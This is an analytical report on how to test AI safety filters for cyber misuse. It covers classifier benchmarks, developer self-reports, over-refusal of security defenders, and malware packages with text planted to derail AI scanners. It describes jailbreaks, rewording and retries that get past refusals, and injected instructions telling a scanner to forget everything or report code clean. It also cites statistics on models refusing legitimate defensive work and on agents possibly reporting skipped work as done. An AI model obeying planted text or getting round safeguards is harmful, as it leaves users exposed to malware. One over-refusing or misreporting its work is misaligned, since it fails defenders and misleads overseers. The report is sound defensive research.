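YuFeng-XGuard-8B was also the most balanced on reasoning, where it missed 13.65% of unsafe text and wrongly flagged 15.77% of safe text.

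Balancing the rates of missed misuse and false blocks is a poor target for a hosted service, where harmful requests are rare. If one request in 1,000 were harmful, about 99 of every 100 blocks would be false at PolyGuard-8B's error rates. To reduce that share, most providers would have to accept more missed misuse or build a narrower filter.

Rankings also change from one test set to another. LlamaGuard had an F1 of 95% on Xin and colleagues' plain prompts, but none of the five LlamaGuard models in *TRACE* scored above 73.14% on its prompts, many of which contained attacks. Even YuFeng-XGuard-8B, which had an overall F1 of 86.11% on final answers in *TRACE*, scored only 35.16% on the hardest of the ten attack strategies. Testers should report results for each attack strategy separately, because an attacker can choose the one that works best.

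### What developers publish about their own filters

Developers can measure things that outsiders can't, such as how much real traffic a filter stops. All the figures in this part come from Anthropic and OpenAI and describe their own systems, although some of the people who attacked those systems were outsiders.

Anthropic's 2025 results come from two different versions of its classifiers. People attacked a prototype for an estimated 4,720 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, meaning one method that gets detailed answers to nearly all the questions in a field, but that prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude's app. A later, practical version raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points on 5,000 real conversations, or about 19 conversations, and increased the computing power needed to run the model by 23.7%. Sharma and colleagues tested this version with automated attacks.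 It would be wrong to credit one system with both the prototype's resistance to human attackers and the later version's low refusal rate.

The successor, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), does have both measurements. It describes a filter with two stages. First, a probe that uses very little compute checks the model's internal activations while the model writes. The probe passes about 5.5% of traffic to a separate classifier that reads the question and answer together, and the system then combines both scores. The probe can tolerate many false alarms because a suspicious score at the first stage leads to a second check rather than a refusal.

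The table compares this system with three earlier designs. A "high-risk vulnerability" is an attack that got answers to more than five of eight test questions, each with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| Anthropic's design (self-reported) | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attack queries | Real traffic refused | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% | 100 |
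| One classifier for the whole exchange | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Probe, then classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The savings in computation are large and credible. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts the new system's computing overhead at about 1%, which is consistent with 3.5% of the earlier system's 23.7% overhead, or about 0.8%.

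The improvement in refusals is less clear. Anthropic describes an 87% drop, from 0.38% to 0.05%. But Cunningham and colleagues remeasured the older type of design and found that it refused 0.073% of traffic, so the drop within their own table is about 32%. Two of the intermediate designs refused less than the final one. Anthropic's summary also calls 0.05% the refusal rate on harmless queries, while the paper defines it as the share of all queries that the filter would refuse. Some of those refusals may have been correct, so 0.05% is a reassuringly low upper limit on the share of traffic blocked wrongly.

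The evidence for greater resistance to attack is weaker than it appears in the table. Even if the final system were exactly as vulnerable as the first, attackers would find at most one vulnerability in 198,000 queries about 15% of the time. The attackers' rewards and questions also changed between rounds. No participant in the reward programme found a universal jailbreak for the design with two classifiers in sequence, but experts outside the programme did, using automated tools and considerable effort. Whether a reward programme finds a jailbreak therefore depends on who takes part and how hard they try.

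These filters cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Their low refusal rates don't carry over to filters for hacking, where harmful and legitimate requests look much more alike. Even for these filters, the average understates false blocks for some users. Sharma and colleagues found that false blocks rose more noticeably for chemistry questions than for traffic as a whole.

OpenAI's headline figure for GPT-6 Astra, a 91.5% refusal rate on cyber jailbreaks, measures the model's trained refusals, not the filter. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains that the jailbreak tests leave out production safeguards, including classifiers. The card also says that the fixed set of attack prompts came from attacker models instructed to get past GPT models, and that OpenAI expected older models to score lower. Part of the gap between models' scores may therefore reflect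 how OpenAI chose the attacks. OpenAI reduced another possible bias by generating half the prompts with an attacker it had not used for training.

OpenAI says its production classifiers make it much harder to get harmful help. To measure how much harder, a tester would need to run the same attacks with the classifiers on and off. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) mentions a "significant compute cost" for monitoring agents for unauthorised actions, but this shouldn't be counted as compute used by the misuse filter.

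### Requests blocked and harm prevented

Blocking a request prevents harm only if the person gives up or ends up with a less effective result. Attackers can try again, or divide a project into requests that look harmless separately. A test on single prompts would count the first approach as a block and the second as a series of legitimate requests, even if both attackers finish the project. Tests should instead measure whether an attacker can complete the whole harmful task within a fixed number of attempts. OpenAI uses this approach in one of its tests of Astra, where the model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of n attempts.

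Sharma and colleagues offer a simple model of how blocked steps reduce harm, in which a dangerous project is a sequence of steps. At each step, the attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer, a figure based on their most successful red-teamer, and otherwise gets partial information. Suppose a ten-step project needs a detailed answer at every step. If the steps are independent, the chance of getting all ten is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. If the attacker can try each step three times, again independently, the chance of at least one detailed answer at any given step rises to 1 − 0.4³ = 93.6%, and the chance of getting all ten rises to about 52%.

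Sharma and colleagues present their model as an illustration, and real attempts are not independent, but the calculation still shows how much depends on retries. Retries help only an attacker who can recognise a good answer. Non-experts often can't check a claim about chemistry or biology, while someone who asks for code can run it to see whether it works. A filter that misses the same share of requests about hacking as about chemistry or biology will therefore probably prevent less harm from hacking. But repeated attempts also give the provider more chances to notice and suspend the account, an effect that tests on isolated prompts leave out.

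An attack that gets past the filter may also make the model's answers worse. Cunningham and colleagues tried two attack techniques on Claude Opus 4 with a set of difficult science questions. The model's accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one technique and 49% with the other. The filter therefore had some benefit even when it failed to block an attack, because the attacker had to use a technique that made the model less capable.

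The measured failure rate also depends on what counts as a successful attack. In the 2025 red-teaming programme, nine of the 113 reports answered more than six of the ten questions with at least half the detail of an unrestricted model's answers. When Sharma and colleagues required the full detail, no report answered more than five. They also found that the best-scoring reports mostly exploited the grading rather than the classifiers, so some of the apparent filter failures were probably harmless. Experts should read a sample of the successful answers and judge whether they would help anyone.

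### What changes when an attacker can use an open-weight model

A blocked attacker can also switch to an open-weight model, which no provider's filter covers. How much misuse the filter prevents then depends on how far open-weight models are behind the hosted model.

For hacking, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, puts the gap between open-weight and hosted models at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. AISI tested two leading open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. On 70 short tasks covering particular hacking skills, GLM-5.2 matched the best hosted models released four months before it, and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched one released five months before. AISI also used simulated company networks, where a model has to carry out a long attack by itself. On the main one, a 32-step attack, GLM-5.2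 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released almost seven months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than a hosted model that was seven months older and not the best of its time, so its gap on long attacks is larger than 4 to 7 months.

AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has fewer networks than short tasks. It also made no special effort to get the most out of the open-weight models, so the true gap may be slightly smaller. Neither safeguards nor price was much of an obstacle. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused, but a few repeat attempts got past the refusals. One long run on the simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

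One way to read these results is that the filter gives defenders time. Hosted models reach a new level of hacking ability before open-weight models do, and for some months the filter keeps that ability from most attackers while defenders find and fix weaknesses. AISI describes the gap as preparation time. The argument is strongest for the newest models. AISI warns that its estimate can't be used to predict whether open-weight models will repeat the large jumps it saw in Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 in April 2026, and it made the estimate before OpenAI released Astra. If those jumps are harder to copy, the filter gives defenders more than seven months. The delay helps much less if defenders don't use it, or if the filter also keeps the new ability from them.

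The other reading is that the filter mostly burdens people who obey it. An attacker with a little skill can get hacking help from GLM-5.2 at roughly the level of a hosted model from the previous winter, for less money and without being monitored. A hospital's security team may have to stay with the hosted service because of contracts or a lack of staff, and some of its legitimate requests will be blocked. This view is persuasive for any task that a good open-weight model can already do, but it leaves out attackers who are too careless or unskilled to switch after a block. None of these studies tracked what users did after being blocked, so the share who switch is unknown.

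A filter can prevent some harmful tasks while only pushing others to a different model. To find out which tasks it prevents, a tester can run them on the best available open-weight model as well as on the hosted model with its filter on and off. Suppose the hosted model completes 140 of 200 harmful tasks without its filter and 20 with it. The filter appears to prevent 120. If the open-weight model completes 90 of those 120, the filter prevents only the other 30 for an attacker willing to switch models. It still prevents all 120 for an attacker who won't switch, so its benefit is between 30 and 120 tasks.

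The range needs a date, because the lower figure shrinks whenever someone releases a better open-weight model. Each field also needs its own range. AISI tested only hacking, so its figure of 4 to 7 months can't be used for biological or chemical weapons.

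## Measure how often the filter blocks security defenders

An average false-block rate can hide how often a filter wrongly blocks particular groups, including security defenders, and the filter can block defenders while they are responding to an attack. A tester therefore has to measure defenders' false-block rate separately.

### Why defensive and offensive requests look alike

Suppose an analyst finds an unfamiliar script on a company server, and its author has scrambled the code to hide what it does. The analyst might ask a hosted model for any of these:

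| Request about the script | What a defender gains | What an attacker gains |
|---|---|---|
| Unscramble the code | Knowledge of what the intruder did | A readable script to reuse |
| Explain how it survives a restart | A way to remove it for good | A technique for other malware |
| List the servers it contacts | Addresses to block | Very little |
| Write a rule that detects it | A way to find other infected machines | A hint about what to change |
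| Change it until the rule misses it | A test of whether the rule is too narrow | Malware that evades detection |

The first two requests would read the same if they came from someone who had copied the script and wanted to use it. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of asking how a persistence mechanism works, meaning the part of a malicious program that keeps it running after a restart. The question doesn't show whether it comes from an analyst who wants to remove the mechanism or an attacker who wants to build one.

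A filter that reads only the text has to treat two people who send identical text alike. It can do better on the other rows, because blocking a request for the script's server addresses prevents almost no misuse, while blocking a request to evade detection prevents a good deal of it and inconveniences fewer defenders. A useful test therefore needs requests from several rows, because a filter that blocks everything about malware could score the same on the last row as one that blocks only that row's requests.

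### The student competition study

Campbell, Kale and their colleagues at Scale AI, which sells training data and evaluations to AI developers, studied 2,390 single-question conversations from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition. In this American contest, student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. The researchers counted every prompt as legitimate and therefore every refusal as an error.

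The models refused 291 of the 2,390 requests, or 12.2%. The rates differed widely between models, between tasks and between ways of asking.

| Requests | Share refused |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 19.5% |
| GPT-4o | 10.2% |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an open-weight model | 6.6% |
| System hardening (making a system's settings more secure) | 43.8% |
| Malware analysis | 34.3% |
| Vulnerability assessment | 22.7% |
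| Incident response | 18.9% |
| Log analysis | 0% |
| With attack vocabulary / without | 30.5% / 11.2% |
| With a claim of authorisation / without | 21.8% / 11.6% |

"Attack vocabulary" here means any of 11 words, such as "exploit", "payload" or "bypass". A claim of authorisation is a phrase such as "blue team" (the defending side), "authorized" or "our network".

Surprisingly, students who said they were authorised to do the work got more refusals than students who didn't. When Campbell and colleagues had this claim removed from the prompts, the refusal rate fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. They suggest that the models may have learned to treat such claims as a warning sign because people who try to get around safeguards often make them. They also suggest that a justification may mark a request as sensitive.

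If the effect is real, it matters most for automated defence. A company that builds a security agent normally writes in the system prompt that the agent has permission to analyse threats, and on these figures that sentence could make refusals more likely. An agent may also be unable to reword a refused request as a person would, and could report a task as complete after skipping the refused part. The study didn't test agents, so both points are predictions.

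### How far to trust the study's numbers

The three models date from 2024, and providers have since changed both their models and their filters, so the rates are out of date. The rates are also based only on the models' responses and do not separate trained refusals from blocks by a filter. Llama is an open-weight model, so its 6.6% probably reflects trained refusal alone. The split is unknown for the two hosted models.

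The researchers detected refusals by searching the answers for set phrases, and they counted vague, generic advice as a refusal, along with outright denials. In *AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders*, a blog post about the study, Campbell (2026) describes the 12.2% as outright refusals and says that vague answers would raise it. Under the paper's definition, the 12.2% already includes vague answers, so it can't be read as the share of students who were refused outright.

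The search also counted an answer as a refusal if it contained "potentially malicious" or "could be used for", and a good answer about a suspicious script is quite likely to contain one of these phrases. This would inflate the measured refusal rate for malware analysis in particular, and perhaps the gap between prompts with and without attack vocabulary.

Three of the researchers checked the phrase search by reading 200 answers. The phrase search flagged 50% as refusals, while the readers flagged 35%. The two methods agreed on 80% of the answers. These figures imply that both methods flagged 65 answers, the phrase search alone flagged 35, and the readers alone flagged 5. Campbell and colleagues conclude that their published rates are upper bounds.

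That doesn't follow. A random 200 of the study's answers should contain about 24 flagged ones, but this sample had 100, so it must have contained far more flagged answers than the full set did. If the researchers drew half the sample from flagged answers and half from the rest, 65% of flagged answers were real refusals and 5% of the others were refusals that the search missed. Applied to the whole study, this gives

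0.65 × 12.2% + 0.05 × 87.8% ≈ 12.3%,

which is almost exactly the published rate. The estimate of missed refusals comes from only five answers, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 18%. The overall figure of 12.2% is reasonable, but the errors may not cancel in the same way within each task.

Several of the most quotable results come from small groups. The published rates imply that only about 120 of the 2,390 prompts contained attack vocabulary. Among these, the models refused 50% of prompts that also claimed authorisation and 28.7% of those that didn't. The rates also imply that the 50% figure comes from only about ten prompts, five of them refused, so its 95% interval runs from roughly 19% to 81%.

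The same problem may affect the 43.8% for system hardening, because the paper's text gives rates by task without the number of prompts. Seven refusals out of 16 would give that figure, and so would 70 out of 160. It is also odd that system hardening has the highest rate. Campbell and colleagues attribute the high rates to the overlap between defensive and offensive language, but a request to secure a server's settings has little of that language. Their explanation fits malware analysis much better.

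Attack vocabulary also explains less about the refusals than the headline comparison suggests. The researchers compared all prompts that contained the words with all prompts that didn't. The abstract describes these groups as semantically equivalent, but students who write "exploit" are often asking for something different from students who don't. Only about 36 of the 291 refusals were of prompts with the words, so removing the words would have left most refusals in place.

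The researchers' attempt to predict refusals supports this. They measured each predictor by its AUC, the probability that it gives a randomly chosen refused prompt a higher score than a randomly chosen answered one. Guessing would score 0.5. A predictor that used only attack words and authorisation claims reached 0.572, while one that used embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text's overall meaning) reached 0.827. The researchers conclude that models respond to closeness in meaning to harmful requests and not just to keywords. That is plausible, although a predictor based on words that appear in 5% of prompts would score poorly even if those words had a strong effect.

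The rewriting experiment comes closest to showing a cause, but it lacks a control. According to the appendix, the researchers rewrote prompts that a model had already refused. Because answers vary from run to run, the model would have answered some of these prompts if the researchers had sent them again unchanged. The fall from 21.8% to 13.7% also amounts to only about ten prompts.

The one example in the appendix raises another doubt, about whether the requests are defensive. A student asked for a tool that would try default passwords on every web application on a network every five seconds, to train a team for a competition. Llama refused, then helped after the rewriting. This is a request for an attack tool, and some providers would reasonably want to refuse it. A competition prompt can be authorised without being defensive, so a tester should have experts label each request rather than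 rely on where it came from.

The evidence still supports a weaker but useful finding. In 2024, three widely used models failed to help with roughly one in eight requests from people doing authorised security work, and mentioning permission probably didn't make the models more likely to help. It is unknown whether the refusals disadvantaged the students. According to the methods section, the researchers planned to compare each team's refusal rate with its competition score, but the paper reports no result.

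### The Hugging Face investigation

The evidence about 2026 models in the rest of this section comes from individual cases and complaints, which show that hosted models block defenders but not how often.

The best-documented case is the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face by agents from an OpenAI test. They got in through a malicious dataset, collected passwords and access keys, and moved between internal systems over a weekend. Hugging Face then had to make sense of a log of more than 17,000 of their actions.

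The responders used language-model agents to read the log. They wanted to build a timeline, find traces that would identify the intruder elsewhere, list the credentials it had touched, and separate real damage from decoy activity. The providers' safeguards blocked the requests, which contained many real attack commands. The team then switched to GLM-5.2 and says it did in hours what would usually take days.

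The first disclosure didn't name the models that had failed. On 27 July, Hugging Face published a longer account, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026). *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) reports that this account identifies the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which "refused a large part of that work". This wording implies that some requests got through, whereas the earlier statement made the attempt sound like a complete failure. "A large part" could mean 40% or 95%, and neither phrase shows whether a filter or a trained refusal was responsible.

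The competition study found no refusals for log analysis, yet Hugging Face had trouble with the same task, probably because the contents of the logs differed. A student who asks how to search a log sends harmless text, while a responder who uploads an intruder's commands sends the attack itself. A test made of questions about log analysis would therefore have missed the problem Hugging Face had.

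How much harm the blocks did is less clear than most retellings suggest. Talos, the security research group at the networking company Cisco, says that switching to another model delayed the response. Hugging Face's machine learning head, Yacine Jernite, told CNBC that the company contained the attack very quickly with GLM-5.2. But ChinaTalk's *China on the Hugging Face Incident* concludes that the company used the model mostly to investigate the attack afterwards. It cites the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who read the later technical reports and found no evidence that open models played a significant part in real-time defence.

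The dates support ChinaTalk's reading. The attack ran from 9 to 13 July, and Hugging Face wrote on Thursday 16 July that it had detected the intrusion "earlier this week", so a faster analysis would have had a day or two at most to interrupt the attacker. The blocks delayed the responders, but no one has published how long the delay was, and there is no evidence that it let the attacker get further.

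Hugging Face advised defenders to have a capable model ready to run on their own machines before an incident, but added that the experience "is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

Others went further, and several of them had something to gain. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, called it dangerous to rely on closed models during an attack. Forlini notes in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* (2026) that Delangue's business depends on open models and that he has opposed restrictions on them. David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's adviser on AI, argued that American models shouldn't be limited on tasks that Chinese models don't refuse. His argument doesn't extend to newer abilities that only hosted models have. In *When Guardrails Go Wrong* (2026), the AI teacher and entrepreneur Andrew Ng welcomed the case as a clear example for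 his campaign against limits on open-weight models. Cisco also has a commercial interest, since it sells security products.

These interests are a reason to be careful about generalising from one company's experience, but not to doubt that the blocks happened. Hugging Face hosts open models as its business and could switch quickly, as Cisco Talos points out, so a block would probably delay most organisations longer than it delayed Hugging Face. But few defenders need to submit thousands of live attack commands at once.

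### Complaints about Claude Fable 5

Security researchers complained about Anthropic's filters soon after Fable 5 came out in June 2026. *Cybersecurity researchers aren't happy about the guardrails on Anthropic's Fable* (Franceschi-Bicchierai, 2026), published the day after the release, quotes Valentina Palmiotti of IBM's X-Force security team, who said the model rejected anything even tangentially related to cybersecurity, including a request to read a blog post. When the filter fires, Fable pauses the chat and shows a notice that its safety measures flagged the message.

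The blog post example is credible, because Anthropic's checks cover web pages as well as the user's words. But complaints from launch week are nearly useless for measuring how often the filter blocks defenders, because people who get an answer have no reason to post about it and a provider may adjust a new filter within days.

A more informative case comes from an attempt to show that Fable 5's safeguards were too weak. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, reviewed a White House report on an alleged jailbreak of the model. In her account, which Willison (2026) quotes, the researchers behind the report gave Fable 5, Mythos and Opus open-source code with known vulnerabilities and new code in which they had planted flaws. They asked the models to "review the code for security issues", and Fable 5 refused. They then asked the models to "fix this code", and used several manual steps to turn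 the output into scripts that test the patches.

The US government treated the report as evidence of a jailbreak and used export controls to block distribution of Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Moussouris considers the same behaviour normal defensive work. According to an article in *The Atlantic* that Willison also quotes, Anthropic had sent her the report for her opinion, and she says the company isn't paying her.

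Both sides have a point, because the two requests involve nearly the same work. A programmer who asks for a security review wants to find and fix flaws, so the refusal was a false block. But a fix shows where the flaw was, and an attacker could look for the same flaw in unpatched copies. If rewording the request gets the help, the filter delays an honest programmer about as much as an attacker and prevents little misuse.

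The filter probably caused Fable 5's refusal if the Mythos version in this test answered the same request and, like Mythos 5, lacked Fable 5's classifiers.

### Reading a block as a sign of a vulnerability

CrowdStrike, which sells security software, has proposed that defenders treat these blocks as clues to vulnerabilities. Its *When AI Guardrails Expose Vulnerabilities*, published in October 2026, calls this "Guardrail-Based Vulnerability Discovery". If a model will discuss most of a company's code but a safeguard stops it on one file, that file may deserve a closer look.

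How much blocks help in finding vulnerable code depends on how much more often the filter blocks requests about vulnerable code than about sound code. In a hypothetical example, a company has 1,000 files, 50 of which contain a flaw an attacker could use. The company makes one request per file, and the filter blocks 60% of requests about flawed files and 20% of requests about sound ones. That means it blocks requests about 30 flawed files and 190 sound ones. A blocked file has a 14% chance of containing a flaw, compared with 5% for a file picked at random. That is a fair reason to check the blocked files first, but the other 20 flawed files weren't blocked, so an unblocked file may still be flawed.

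If the filter blocked files with and without vulnerabilities equally often, a block wouldn't indicate whether a file was vulnerable. Moussouris's account suggests this can happen, because the wording of the request determined whether it was blocked while the code stayed the same. A tester can check by sending files with known vulnerabilities before and after repair, with identical instructions. If the block rate barely changes, the filter is reacting to the instructions or the subject, and the method won't work for that service.

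Even a method that works has two drawbacks. An attacker who obtains the code can read the same signal, and a company that deliberately provokes blocks could lose its account.

### A test for defenders

The study and the cases point to a test with three parts: matched requests, real incident material and a measure of lost time.

Security experts write a matched pair of requests for each piece of material, such as a malware sample or a vulnerable program. One request has a clearly defensive goal and the other a clearly offensive goal, and the two should be as similar as possible in length, vocabulary and technical difficulty. For a malicious script, the pair might be a request for a detection rule and a request to make the script evade that rule. Requests that could come from either attackers or defenders, such as "explain how this works", belong in a separate group, because whether the filter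 should block them is a policy decision.

The results of 200 pairs might look like this (the numbers are invented):

| | Defender's request stopped | Defender's request answered |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker's request stopped | 80 | 50 |
| Attacker's request answered | 5 | 65 |

The system stopped 130 of the attackers' requests (65%) and 85 of the defenders' (42.5%). In the 80 pairs where it stopped both, it was probably responding to the subject of the requests rather than their goal. Those are the pairs to show the provider, because a filter that gave more weight to the goal could allow the defender's request without helping the attacker.

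The tester can then change one feature of the defender's requests at a time. One version adds a claim of authorisation, another replaces words such as "exploit" with neutral ones, and a third describes an attack in progress. Campbell says that descriptions of an active incident made models somewhat more likely to help, but gives no figure, so the effect is worth measuring. The tester should also resend the original requests unchanged. This control, which the competition study lacked, shows how many outcomes change by chance.

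Measuring effects of this kind takes more prompts than the study had. If removing a claim of authorisation changes 12% of prompts from refused to answered and 4% from answered to refused, measuring the 8-point difference to within 4 points takes about 370 prompts, each tested with and without the claim.

The best test material comes from an organisation's own past incidents, with live passwords and personal data replaced by fakes of the same length and format. The tester should submit it the way the organisation's tools do, because the size of each request affects how much of the material gets through the filter.

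Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a frontier-lab agent intrusion* reports that the company's log contained 17,613 actions. Suppose 0.5% of the entries in a log that size would each trigger the filter, and that they are scattered at random. A batch of 100 entries would then have a 39% chance (1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰) of containing at least one trigger, so the filter would block about 39% of the log. With batches of 10, it would block about 5%. Smaller batches let more of the log through but make it harder for the model to connect distant events, so a tester also has to check the quality of the analysis.

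In a real log, entries that trigger the filter tend to occur in groups because an intruder tries many versions of one command. Hugging Face grouped its 17,613 actions into about 6,280 clusters. To calculate confidence intervals, a tester should therefore resample whole clusters or, better, whole incidents.

Quality is easiest to score on an incident that people have already investigated. The tester lists the facts a good analysis should find, such as the machines reached and the credentials stolen, and counts how many appear in the model's answer. This catches vague answers that a search for refusal phrases would miss, as well as agents that skip blocked material and then report success. The tester scores answers from a fallback model the same way but totals them separately.

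**Time lost.** Cisco Talos advises security teams to start by auditing their refusal rate. This is good advice, since an organisation's own records reflect its real mix of work, though they omit requests that analysts have stopped making because they expect a refusal. But the refusal rate by itself is a poor measure of lost time, because an analyst may get past one block with ten seconds of rewording and spend an afternoon on another.

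The tester should measure the time from the first request to a correct result, with the filter on and off. Analysts should be free to reword requests or switch tools as they would at work. The tester should give the same task to different analysts of similar skill in each condition, because anyone who has already solved it will be faster the second time.

Suppose analysts work through 100 tasks and the filter interrupts 12. In ten of these, rewording the request solves the problem in 2 minutes. In the other two, the analysts have to spend 3 hours each time setting up another model. The total loss is 20 minutes plus 6 hours, an average of 3.8 minutes per task. Those two tasks account for about 95% of the loss, so the report should give the longest delays as well as the average. If a self-hosted model had been ready and each switch had taken 20 minutes, the total would have fallen to one hour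 with the same refusal rate.

The record for each delay should also show whether the attacker was still active. A three-hour delay in writing up a finished incident wastes staff time, while the same delay during an intrusion could let the attacker reach more machines. In a simulated exercise, the tester can count how many more machines the attacker reaches when the defenders' filter is on.

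## Test the effect on software supply-chain security

Most software depends on packages, which are code that other people wrote and published. Developers download them from public registries, mainly npm for JavaScript and PyPI for Python. An attacker who gets a malicious package into a registry can reach everyone who installs it, so many teams now ask a language model to check packages before installing them. If a safety filter stops that check, the attack may get through. An agent can also carry out a supply-chain attack, but testing for that takes a different kind of experiment.

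### How a scanner reads a package

A package scanner usually runs when someone publishes a new version or is about to install one. It unpacks the archive, picks out the files most likely to contain an attack, and sends them to a language model. Other software then allows the package, holds it or alerts someone, depending on the model's answer. The scan has to finish before installation, because many packages can run code as soon as someone installs them.

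Cohen (2026) explains in *The malware that wants your AI scanner to look away* that the scanner sends the model an instruction saying it is a malware analyst, followed by the suspicious file. Cohen works for JFrog, which sells tools for checking packages. Attackers often scramble their code, and a model can often explain what a scrambled file is meant to do where fixed rules fail. But the model reads the instruction and the file as one run of text and can't reliably tell where one ends and the other begins.

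A scanner can't avoid hostile text, because the attacker wrote the file it has to scan. Deleting comments (notes in the code that the computer skips) before the scan would help only a little. A reader commenting on *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis* (Schneier, 2026) pointed out that an attacker could put the same text in variable names or in code that never runs.

Some attackers add text to their packages to persuade AI scanners that the code is safe. Infosecurity Magazine's *Malware Manipulates AI Detection in Latest npm Package Breach* describes a fake version of a popular npm plugin that contained an instruction for the model to forget everything it knew because the code was legitimate. The package had nearly 17,000 installs, but this doesn't show that the instruction worked, because npm had left the package up even after another project labelled earlier versions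 malicious in February 2024.

Attackers use refusal trigger text for a different purpose, to leave the scan with no verdict.

### The June 2026 packages

Shai-Hulud is a family of malware that has been stealing developers' passwords and access keys since September 2025. Some versions use the stolen access to publish more malicious packages. According to Zscaler's *Shai-Hulud Campaign Evolution* (2026), the attackers released the malware's full source code in May 2026, so other groups can reuse it.

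In June, a variant called Hades appeared on PyPI. Socket, a company that sells package scanning, found 37 malicious package files in the first wave and 23 more in the second (*Mini Shai-Hulud, Miasma, and Hades Worms Target Bioinformatics and MCP Developers*). The second wave included hijacked versions of real bioinformatics tools, as well as packages with names like "rsquests", which catch people who mistype "requests". The malware searches a developer's machine for credentials to code repositories, cloud services and AI tools.

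The main malicious file begins with a long comment that contains fake system instructions and text on forbidden subjects. JavaScript skips the comment, so it doesn't change what the malware does. SC Media reports that the text includes instructions to help produce biological and nuclear weapons. Socket thinks the attackers wanted to stop a model's analysis before it reached the malicious code underneath. Socket adds that this works only against badly designed scanners, and that checks without a language model, such as pattern matching and rules about a program's behaviour, still detect the malware.

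Accounts differ on whether the text asks the model for a safe verdict. Zscaler quotes the security company StepSecurity, which says the text tells the model to ignore the code below and report the package as clean. The Hacker News (2026) also says the text asks for a "safe" classification, but Cohen says the sample he examined never asks for a safe verdict.

These accounts may describe different files. Cohen's sample ran through an npm installation script, and JFrog (2026) had found 96 hijacked versions of Red Hat packages on npm, while Socket and Zscaler described PyPI packages. Zscaler also lists two versions of the PyPI file. Alternatively, one block of text may have had both aims, since Socket mentions fake instructions and forbidden subjects.

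A team that holds back every package that gets no verdict is protected against text that makes the model refuse, but not against text that tells it to answer "clean". A tester should therefore try both kinds of text and count the results separately.

The campaign gives little evidence about how often the technique worked. Neither Socket nor Cohen names a scanner that let a package through because of the planted comment. Socket shows its own AI scanner correctly analysing the package langchain-core-mcp, but that package lacked the file containing the comment, so the result doesn't show how the scanner handles the comment.

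A scanner could also have missed some of the packages for reasons unrelated to filters. In the hijacked bioinformatics tools, the attackers put the code that starts the malware in a compiled file, and the readable Python code looked normal. A scanner that read only the Python code would have missed the attack with the filter off too. To measure the filter's effect, a tester needs malicious packages that the scanner catches with the filter off.

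### One file, several models

Cohen gave one of the malicious files to several models, in the ways people normally use them.

| Setup | Result |
|---|---|
| Claude: chat app, API and Claude Code, a coding agent | Blocked every time |
| Gemini: chat app | Found the malware |
| Gemini: API | Blocked |
| ChatGPT | Found the malware and the planted text |
| DeepSeek | Found the malware and the planted text |
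| Qwen, running locally | Found the malware and the planted text |

Cohen watched some of the blocked answers form. The model had started to describe the suspicious code, and even the planted text, when a refusal replaced what it had written. This suggests that a filter blocked the answers, since a model that declines by itself doesn't usually delete a half-finished analysis. It also contradicts Cohen's statement that the planted text keeps the model from reading the malware, because in these cases the model evidently read it and the filter withheld the analysis.

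Cohen concludes that the results depended on whether a guardrail was in front of the model. ChatGPT doesn't fit this explanation well, because OpenAI also runs filters for biology and cybersecurity. The results more likely depended on whether each provider's filter reacted to this particular text.

A developer who tried the file in Gemini's chat app would conclude that Gemini could handle it, but a scanner built on the API would get no verdict. Tests therefore need to access the model the same way the scanner will.

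Cohen tested only one file, and his write-up gives neither the model versions nor the number of runs. He didn't test a copy without the planted text, and the rest of the file was real malware, so Claude's cyber filter might have blocked it anyway. Tom's Hardware's *New malware campaign tricks AI scanners with fake nuclear weapon prompts* mentions that a user on X got a "Chat paused" message when he gave the file to Anthropic's Fable, but the article calls this unscientific, and the malware alone might have triggered that message too.

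### Why an earlier study found no effect

*Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation* (Guzmán Lorenzo, 2026), from a few months earlier, seems to contradict Cohen's result. Guzmán Lorenzo tested ways to confuse Claude Opus 4.6 when it analyses JavaScript. He inserted text into a harmless program that draws a graph, including system prompts about chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. The model recognised the inserted text as dead code or attempted prompt injection and carried on without refusing.

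The model behaved differently when he inserted readable functions that did what malware does, such as collecting credentials or writing ransom notes. Through the API, he recorded refusals in all three runs with Opus 4.6 and all three with the smaller Haiku 4.5. The wording of the request also mattered. On a version of the harmless program with misleading variable names, he recorded refusals in none of five runs with a plain request, one of five with a practical framing, and all five with a security framing.

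At least five differences could explain why Cohen's Claude runs were blocked and these weren't:

| | Cohen | Guzmán Lorenzo |
|---|---|---|
| Date | June 2026 | March and April 2026 |
| Model | Claude, version not stated | Claude Opus 4.6 |
| Weapons text | Written by an attacker | Written by the researcher |
| Rest of the file | Working malware | A harmless program |
| Task | Decide whether the file is malicious | Analyse the program |

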